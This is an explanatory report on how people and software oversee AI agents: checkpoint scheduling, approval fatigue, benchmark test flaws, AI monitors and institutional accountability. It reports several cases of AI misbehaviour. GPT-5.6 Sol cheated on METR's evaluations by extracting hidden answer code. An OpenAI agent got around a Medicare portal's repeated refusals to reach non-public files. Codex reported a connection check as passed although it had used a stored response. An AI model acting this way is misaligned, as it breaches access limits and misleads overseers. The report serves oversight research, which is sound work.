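The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models. A better agent would produce more good plans, so people would have fewer flaws to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. The remaining flaws might also be harder to see. But the participants were doing other people's tasks in a simulation, with small bonuses for getting them right, and someone paying off their own credit card would probably read the plan more carefully.

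### Where to put the checks

Checking every step can take longer than doing the task, but checking only at the end can mean redoing most of it. Zhou and colleagues tried to calculate the best points to check during the task.

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents. Seven disliked that they could confirm the work only at the end. Participants looked at the final result and, if it seemed wrong, usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake. They told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid everything from there. The researchers call this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

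Their model turns the pattern into expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If every step takes equally long, the expected time from *i* to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [d(m − i) + r(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

Here *c* is the time to confirm that the work looks right, *d* the time to inspect one step while searching for a mistake, and *r* the time the agent needs to redo one step. The sum runs over every step *m* between the two checks where the first error could have occurred. V is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. The formula leaves out the time the user spends telling the agent what to fix, because the user has to do that wherever the checks fall. The model works backwards from the end of the task, picking the next check that makes T smallest.

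In a shopping task from their experiment, the agent takes eight steps of about 20 seconds each. If it makes a mistake in the first step and the user checks only at the end, it has to repeat all eight steps, and the task takes about 320 seconds. If the user checks after the second step, the agent repeats only two steps, and the task takes about 200 seconds. But if the mistake is in the eighth step, the agent repeats only that step either way, so the earlier check wastes time.

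Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks along the way cut the total time by about 29% when the agent erred early, made almost no difference when it erred in the middle, and added 4.5% when it erred late. On average, they cut the time per task from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.5%. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred checking along the way.

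This comparison is fairer than PISTA's because participants had the same display for finding mistakes in both versions, so the main difference was when they checked. However, it measured time and didn't show that people caught more errors.

The saving is also smaller for a reliable agent than the comparison suggests, because every pair of runs compared contained an error. By the researchers' own accuracy estimates, about a third of runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The model accounts for this by scheduling fewer checks as the agent improves.

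A more serious problem is that the model assumes users recognise a mistake whenever they check. Half of the participants who faced an invented aquarium price did not recognise the mistake. If people often miss mistakes, checking helps less than the model predicts, and it may leave them sure that the earlier steps were right. The model also measures only time, so deleting the wrong file counts as a delay. Zhou and colleagues suggest including factors besides time, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

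### Approving by habit

The main objection to asking users during the run is that they will stop reading the questions. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In the earlier post about the incidents, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

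Neither figure proves that people are careless. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, 30 of which are bad. A perfectly attentive user rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate but stops only about one bad command on average. Telling these users apart requires knowing which commands were bad. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that researchers measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether they recover, instead of just noting that an approval button exists.

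Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

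This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%, and the fall over a session fits habit. But habit within a session can't fully explain the result, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may not have understood the command. Others may have thought they had nothing to lose in a test environment, and people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. An independent replication on people's own projects would be useful.

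Users' behaviour outside the experiment suggests the same thing, though. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

In interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that attention varied with the risk and complexity of the task, trust in the agent and time pressure. Several practitioners skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too long to read. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they also reject plans because they have thought of something better, so the rejection rate doesn't measure attention.

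### Asking rarely, and about the right things

The natural response is to have the agent ask less often. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents stop for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It also recommends an explicit rule for each of several actions: transferring money, deleting data, handling passwords and other credentials, changing permissions and messaging outsiders. Under such a policy, an agent could read files and run tests without asking, but would stop for confirmation before deleting branches on a shared server.

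This would remove most of the interruptions and leave the rest where a mistake would do the most harm. It may also keep people better able to answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight needs, leaving people least prepared for the rare cases where those abilities matter most. Fewer questions would make oversight less tedious, but a person who rarely hears from an agent may lose track of what it is doing.

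Showing people fewer prompts probably won't be enough on its own. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts, so people might still miss most of them if prompts were rare. The prompt also has to make the danger easy to recognise. A line of code that deletes everything matching a pattern looks much like any other line of code, so people are less likely to approve it without thinking if the prompt describes the effect, as in "This will delete 14 branches that other people use."

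*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen et al., 2026) supports this. It studied agents that operate a computer and found that the choice of oversight strategy affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. The paper concludes that more human involvement is not enough by itself, and that supervision has to highlight the moments that matter and help people recognise them in time to step in.

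Irreversible actions are easier to flag for the user, because a company can list most of them in advance. Surprising actions are harder to flag, because whether an action is surprising depends on what the user wanted. The agent that picked the wrong job to cancel had apparently assumed that a similar name was good enough. An agent that estimates a ticket price deletes nothing and spends nothing, so no rule about irreversible actions would flag it. PISTA's list of decisions at the start is one attempt to expose such assumptions early, but PISTA writes the list itself, so the user may never hear about a decision it left out.

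## Having software check first and people judge what it flags

When an agent makes up a ticket price, the price appears in its calculation but on none of the pages it opened. A monitor could compare every figure in the calculation with the pages in the action log and flag the one without a source for the user. The user would then need to look into one number instead of a whole run.

One reason to have software check first is that agents produce so much. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, in The Free Press Journal, points out that so many could overwhelm human referees. Checking is also often much easier than doing the work. An agent may need an hour to find and fix a crash on empty files, but a test that opens an empty file takes a second.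 Software also doesn't get bored, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. People could save their attention for questions only they can answer, such as whether five tuna recipes out of six are enough.

How well this works depends on what the software can establish:

- A test runs the work on particular inputs and compares the results with what somebody expected. It shows that the work is right in those cases, provided the expectation was right.
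- A formal proof is an argument written so precisely that a program can check every step. It shows that a statement holds in every case it covers, provided the statement says what people meant.
- An AI monitor reads the work, or the log of how the agent did it, and gives an opinion. It can raise problems that nobody thought to test for, but it can also be wrong.

### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

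SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from 12 open-source projects. An agent gets the code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail until the problem is fixed, and the others check that the rest of the software still works. The fix counts as correct if it passes all the tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly of two types.

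In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One problem was to write a tool that reads a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In 18.8% of the problems, the tests were too wide. One problem was described as fixing a function that misses a solution to an equation, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

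The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. But these flaws had survived an earlier review, in which three experts looked at each problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI gave a likely reason in a later audit of another benchmark. Programmers write such tests to confirm one specific change, and don't need them to accept every other way of solving the problem.

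A model can also pass an unfair test because it remembers the answer. The problems come from public code that AI companies use for training. On one problem, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description didn't explicitly ask for, along with the software version that introduced it.

The opposite error is to accept work that a person would send back. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 changes that AI agents wrote for three of the SWE-bench projects. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes go into a project. For comparison, the four also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

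After adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers, METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards, and others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. But someone who relied on the tests alone would have accepted many changes that needed more work.

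The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, even though their own projects had already accepted them all. The maintainers lacked some of their usual tools, and standards differ between reviewers, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the person is right whenever a person and a test disagree.

METR also looked for good work that the tests had rejected, and found it in only one of the 27 problems it checked. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two counted different things. OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct fix, while METR counted cases in which they had done so, so an unfair test didn't add to METR's count if the fix was wrong anyway.

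### Eleven hours or more than 270

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

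The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

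The tests record only that the model passed, so a person has to look at how it passed and decide whether that counts. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under all three methods. A developer who trained a model to pass the same tests could end up rewarding shortcuts.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Testing 1,000 inputs can't rule out a mistake on the next one, but a proof can cover every input. However, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, notes that without expert review it is hard to establish whether a proof is right.

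Lean is a programming language that lets a computer do much of the review. Someone writes a mathematical statement and its proof in Lean, and the software checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, with a 249-page manuscript and Lean versions of all ten proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. A mathematician who trusts Lean can therefore accept the formal statements as true without checking every argument in the manuscript.

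The October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a formal version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Lean is very good at catching sign errors, but only after someone has translated the proof into Lean. People still have to find such errors by reading in the main results without a formal version.

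Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the formal statement. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept it, since the statement is true under that definition. Only a person who knows what the statement was supposed to mean could notice that it isn't about primes.

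Checking a statement and its definitions is a far smaller job than checking hundreds of pages of argument, which is a strong reason to let software go first. The person checking them still needs to know the subject, because definitions in research mathematics often rest on many others. It also helps if that person is independent. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped write the August proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness.

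Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important, or how the model arrived at it. OpenAI said that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted holds that mathematicians still need to understand machine-made arguments and check them collectively.

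Few of the tasks people give agents come with a statement precise enough to prove. Nobody could define a good holiday in Lean, for example. For most work that tests don't cover, the software has to read what the agent did and assess whether it did the job well.

### Finding decisions that nobody mentioned

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models can do this first check for programming work. In its benchmark, AgentMonBench, a monitor must find decisions that a user should check and point to the evidence. The benchmark has three parts with 100 cases each.

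- **SpecGAP** removes requirements. The researchers deleted 484 requirements from documents describing software projects and left the code alone. The monitor has to find important things that the code does but the document no longer mentions. One example is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of AI models.
- **SilentSwap** changes behaviour. Here the document stays the same, and the researchers altered the code in five places per project. Every project still passes its existing tests. For each change, the researchers also wrote a new test that the original code passes and the altered code fails, which the monitor doesn't see.
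- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees the session up to that objection and has to pick out the decision behind it. In one example, the agent's clean-up risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

One of the paper's examples of a silent change is a program that grades answers. The document specifies exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer. The code instead uses semantic similarity, which accepts any answer close enough in meaning.

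Suppose the program grades a model on 100 questions. Sixty answers match the reference exactly, and another 25 are worded differently but pass the similarity check. Counting those 25 raises the model's score from 60% to 85%, although its answers are the same. Some of them deserve credit, such as "Paris, France" where the reference is "Paris". Others might be wrong but pass because their wording is so similar, such as "The treaty was signed in 1918" where the reference is "The treaty was signed in 1919".

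The project's tests might check only that an identical answer scores 1 and an unrelated one scores 0, and both versions of the program would pass. A test with the answer "Paris, France" would show the difference, because exact match scores it 0 and similarity scores it 1, but nobody had a reason to write that test before the change.

A useful monitor would report what the document specifies, what the code does instead, an answer that the two versions grade differently, and the lines responsible. The user might decide to keep the change, because exact match can mark correct answers wrong. But if they wanted to compare the score with last year's, which came from exact match, the 25-point improvement would be meaningless. The monitor can't make this decision without information about why the user wanted the score.

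### Arranging the evidence for the monitor

The line that changes the grading may be in one file, the requirement in a document, and the reported score in another file. Sun and colleagues therefore built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which arranges this material before the monitor reads it. For a grading program it would work like this:

1. It splits the code into small pieces and records the file and line numbers of each.
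2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each with a condition, an operation and a result. When there is an answer to grade, the program compares its meaning with the reference, and marks it correct if the two are close enough.
3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same function, and links functions that call each other or pass data between them. The function that grades an answer might link to the one that calculates the final score.
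4. It ranks the files by how well they match the task document, and the monitor chooses which to open. The monitor then sees the functions that the document refers to, their immediate neighbours in the graph, the matching passages of the document and the original code.

For a coding session, the graph instead groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. Software builds the graph by fixed rules, without a language model, so the graph can't contain invented evidence, but it can leave out something relevant. The monitor decides whether anything is wrong.

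### How well the monitors did

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. The table shows results for three of them, first without the graph and then with it. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| What the measure rewards | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SpecGAP** | | | |
| Semantic F1: finding the removed requirements with few irrelevant findings | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.328 → 0.331 |
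| Question quality: asking a question that would settle a requirement it found | 0.923 → 0.959 | 0.927 → 0.954 | 0.785 → 0.806 |
| Localization F1: pointing to the code behind the requirements | 0.501 → 0.569 | 0.497 → 0.603 | 0.368 → 0.409 |
| **SilentSwap** | | | |
| Change correctness: describing the old and new behaviour | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.223 → 0.268 |
| Localization correctness: identifying the right places, as judged by AI | 0.428 → 0.570 | 0.510 → 0.558 | 0.188 → 0.258 |
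| Localization score: overlap with the exact lines changed | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.294 → 0.425 |
| **FeedbackTrace** | | | |
| Verification point alignment: naming the decision the user should confirm | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| Evidence support: citing evidence that proves the point | 0.533 → 0.585 | 0.518 → 0.598 | 0.450 → 0.573 |
| Evidence hit rate: citing at least one of the reference items | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.480 → 0.600 |

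The semantic F1 score combines the precision of the monitor's findings (P) with its recall of the removed requirements (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A partial match counts as half a match. If a project has five removed requirements and a monitor reports six findings, of which three match fully and one matches partially, the monitor has 3.5 matches. Its precision is 3.5/6, its recall is 3.5/5, and its F1 is 0.64. That is higher than the average F1 of any of the eight models, even with the graph.

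The change correctness score is stricter. A monitor gets 1 for a project if it describes all five changes correctly, 0.5 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.598, so it probably described more than 60% of the changes correctly. But the prompt stated that there were exactly five changes to find, which nobody would know when checking real work.

The graph helped most with finding the right code and less with working out what the code meant. In a few cases it didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol described the silent changes no better with the graph, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse at identifying removed requirements, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly lower on FeedbackTrace for both the decision and the supporting evidence.

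Some of the gains also depend on which judge scores them. Two AI models judged the six measures that need interpretation, and the paper averages their scores. With the graph, Kimi K3's score for localization correctness fell from 0.590 to 0.545 with one judge but rose from 0.430 to 0.570 with the other. The localization score and two other measures are calculated by fixed rules, so they don't depend on a judge, and the graph raised all three for every model.

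The monitors often got the answer wrong even when they had the necessary evidence, and better searching can't fix those errors. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models that used the graph. In FeedbackTrace, the monitor had been shown the relevant events in every failure. In SpecGAP, the code was in view in about three quarters or more of the failures. However, the researchers ran all eight models with reasoning switched off or set to low, and the same models might do better with more reasoning.

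The monitors did worse on long sessions too. Without the graph, three models cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, on average, but in only 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. Longer sessions may be harder for reasons other than length, but the drop still matters because monitors are meant to help most when there is too much for a person to read.

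### False alarms and missed decisions

All the main scores come from cases that contain something to find. In practice, many runs won't, and a monitor that flags everything saves no time. Sun and colleagues ran a separate test with 50 cases that warranted alerting the user and 50 that didn't. These are the results on real coding sessions, with the graph.

| Monitor | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't |
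|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

The graph improved all six of these figures. On the silent changes, however, it increased Luna's false alarms from 52% to 58%.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 runs contain a decision worth checking. At these rates, GLM-5.3 would flag 198 runs, including 54 of those 100. The user would have about 800 fewer runs to review but would miss 46 of the decisions worth checking. Luna would miss only six, but it would flag 850 runs, so the user would hardly save any work. If most alarms are false, users may also start to dismiss them, much as people approve prompts by habit.

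These figures are rough, come from a small number of cases, and may overstate how well the monitors did, because a monitor got credit for raising an alarm even for the wrong reason. FeedbackTrace also uses objections to decide what matters, but users object only to what they notice. It therefore provides little evidence about the decisions people most need a monitor for, those they would never have found on their own.

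A lack of alarms can also be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, because this suggested that the monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learnt to avoid detection.

### From the alarm to the person

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave Codex five research tasks. In one, it had to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. One setting was 70% accurate and found every item the classifier was meant to find. The other was 80% accurate but found only a third of them. Without the review, Codex chose the more accurate setting and explained its assumption afterwards. With the review, it first asked the user, who chose accuracy.

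In another task, Codex reported that a check of its connection to an outside service had passed, but the check had only reused a stored response. With the review, Codex found that it had made no live requests and said the connection remained unverified.

These cases show how a monitor could bring a decision to the user in time, but they are weak evidence that the graph is responsible. The researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without. The review also included instructions for Codex to stop and check particular things, which might have been enough by themselves. And Codex did the reviewing, so it was checking its own work with better tools rather than being checked by an independent monitor.

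AgentMonBench compares monitors with reference answers, so it doesn't measure whether people catch more errors when they see a monitor's findings. People who accepted wrong answers were more confident when they had seen the ticks on the Magentic-UI checklist. A monitor's list of concerns could have a similar effect if users assume that everything not on the list is fine. A study could test this by giving people finished runs with several errors, having the monitor flag only some of them, and counting how many of the unflagged errors people find with and without the monitor's list.

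## Making organisations responsible for checking, not only users

Users usually have to recognise and deal with an agent's errors themselves, whether they review a finished run, approve actions along the way or respond to a monitor's alarms. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that users often can't do this because they lack the information, time or authority. They want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share the responsibility. Otherwise the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they were badly placed to prevent, such as an employee who approves a command they can't understand.

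### One fly standing in for the group

The argument draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The lab averages each fly's speeds first, then averages across the flies.

The agent's results fell within the permitted margin, so they passed the test. The team discovered that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group only after looking at how it had produced the results. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Suppose three flies move at 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second. The average is 12, so an agent that uses only the second fly gets the right answer. If the third fly moved at 20 instead, the average would be 14, but the agent would still report 12.

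Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the gap between what a user asks for and what the agent does. An agent can go wrong when it turns the goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions. In the fly task, the goal was clear and the answer was acceptable, but the agent left out a step that would have made the answer trustworthy.

Ryo, the project's lead researcher, described another error that would be even harder to see. The task was to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can end up one frame out, yet the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. Ryo's quick check was whether the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks, but they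 can still alternate on the graph when the labels are wrong.

### What a person needs before a pause button helps

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the person understands what the agent can do, how it works and where it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** they can see and interpret its actions, including intermediate steps and assumptions.
- **Control:** they can limit its tools and data, require confirmation for some actions and forbid others.
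- **Intervention:** they can pause, correct or reverse its work before errors build up.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh think builders concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. In one study they cite, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone checking the full record would have to read 7,230 words.

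Better instructions help only up to a point. The laboratory team debated how much of the scientific method to put in its prompts. A short prompt left the agent to choose a method, while a detailed one could give away so much of the solution that success would reveal little about the agent. In a small experiment, the detailed prompt led to slightly better results but made the agent more expensive to run. A scientist who has to write out every step also gains less from delegating the work.

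Passi and Singh therefore ask builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. Most of their demands on institutions concern deployers:

- Before adopting an agent, an organisation should secure audit rights. These include access to the logs of any incident, the right to an independent assessment, and clear rules on how long the supplier keeps data and what it must disclose.
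- It should decide in advance what counts as an incident. A result produced by the wrong method should count, as well as a security breach.
- It should name the people who can stop an agent, withdraw its passwords, order a rerun or challenge a result, and give them the time and training to do so.
- Teams and the organisation as a whole should have their own reviews, so that checking doesn't stop with the individual user.

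The fly case supports these demands fairly well. The people who found the shortcut knew the method, had access to the agent's work and were there to evaluate it. Most users are much less well placed to find such a problem. But the case also shows that review after the run can work when people with the right knowledge and access do it. The fieldwork doesn't compare organisations that follow the recommendations with ones that don't, so it is unknown how many more errors organisations would catch by following them.

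### Eighty-eight days in the Medicare case

Sometimes no ordinary user can check what an agent has done. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

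Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The team found it while reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI had started that review only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July.

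OpenAI evidently had enough on record to find the breach, so the first delay happened mainly because nobody looked. Requiring organisations to have a monitor read each log soon after the run could have shortened it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent before it found a way around the blocks, and a monitor could flag an agent that keeps going after a refusal. The portal's own records could also have revealed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it.

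OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, which it emailed on 10 September. A legal deadline for notifying the affected organisation would have addressed this delay most directly. In one of the tabled emails, a ministerial employee cited news reports that OpenAI would disclose new incidents within six business days, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The longer deadline, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI emailed the agency. The audit rights that Passi and Singh recommend would not have helped, because a deployer obtains them as a condition of adopting an agent, and Services Australia hadn't adopted this one.

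The government was responsible for the remaining delays. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's cybersecurity team found the email about 36 hours later in a daily sweep. The team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the agency took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September.

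If staff had monitored an address for urgent notices around the clock, they would have saved most of the 36 hours. A rule to take a non-essential service offline while checking a credible report could have prevented several days of exposure. The government could also require agencies to tell national authorities immediately about any unauthorised access by an AI agent. A rule limited to serious incidents might not have covered this one, because Services Australia had marked it low impact.

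### Legal duties that don't yet apply

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, override its output and stop it. These requirements are close to Passi and Singh's four conditions. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

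These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields covered, and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into certain regulated products. So as of December 2026, Article 14 does not bind anyone. When it does, it will probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that books holidays.

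In the United States, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would require agents that act for consumers on large online platforms to keep records of what they do. Under the June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), agents would keep these records in real time, and users could ask to see any they hadn't told the agent to delete. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape the duty. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the version that Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July as requiring real-time auditable records. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

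The bill would give users better evidence, but under the draft's wording they would still have to request and read the records. It would not have covered the Medicare case, in which the agent was working for OpenAI, not a consumer. Warner's accompanying Secure AI Development Act would set up a system for reporting AI safety incidents, but reporting would be voluntary.

### The shirt that nobody asked the agent to buy

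One company's records may not settle a dispute that involves several companies. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The agent's provider has the instruction, the shop has an order from the user's account, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

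Luitel proposes linking the agent provider's log to external activity records, kept by the other companies involved. The provider turns the user's request into explicit limits, such as "no purchase", and the user approves them. The provider then digitally signs a record of the user's account, the agent and the limits, so that others can tell who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. Every request the agent sends to a company includes a reference number for the task, which the company stores. If the agent tries to buy something despite a "no purchase" limit, the shop checks the order against the signed limits at checkout and refuses it.

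This would stop the purchase even if the user noticed nothing, and it would leave evidence that didn't depend on the agent provider alone. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does part of this by recording the limits a user approved, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. Luitel notes that S. 5051 would not expressly require linked records, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't specify who pays when an agent acts without authorisation.

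### Unread logs, private data and unstated wishes

Records achieve nothing if nobody reads them, as happened in the first Medicare delay. Passi and Singh accept that showing people everything makes oversight worse, so they suggest giving detailed traces to experts on high-stakes tasks, and simple summaries and automatic alerts to novices. An organisation can also have a monitor read the logs first and pay someone to follow up on what it finds.

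Records can be useful later even if nobody read them at the time. Services Australia went through its own logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI's email described. Without those logs, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own agent.

Privacy is harder to deal with. The log of an agent that renews prescriptions contains medical information, which others could misuse or steal if the log is kept. The draft of S. 5051 would prohibit using such data for advertising and let users delete their records, but someone who deletes a log and later disputes a purchase has lost evidence. Luitel's reference number would contain no name or account number. It should also expire quickly, because others can use even a random number to connect a person's activities.

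Deleting everything quickly would protect privacy but could prevent late discoveries. If OpenAI had kept no records for longer than 30 days, its review might have found nothing by August. As a compromise, organisations could delete the full log early but keep a shorter record of which outside systems the agent contacted, when, and whether they denied it access. That record would be enough to prompt an investigation, though not always to complete one.

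The third objection is that an organisation can't know everything the user wanted. An auditor can't tell, for example, whether a traveller would have paid more for a hotel with better transport links. But many checks don't depend on personal preferences, so the organisation can do those and leave users to judge the choices that do. The laboratory can write down its rule to average each fly's measurements before averaging the group, then test every agent against it. An organisation can also check for deleted files or unauthorised access without asking what each user wanted.

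This division of work suits a laboratory or company better than a person using an agent at home, who has no employer to negotiate audit rights or pay for a reviewer. For home users, the agent's provider would have to do most of the checking that Passi and Singh want from deployers, and the law would have to require it.

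## Whether the agent's own account can be relied on

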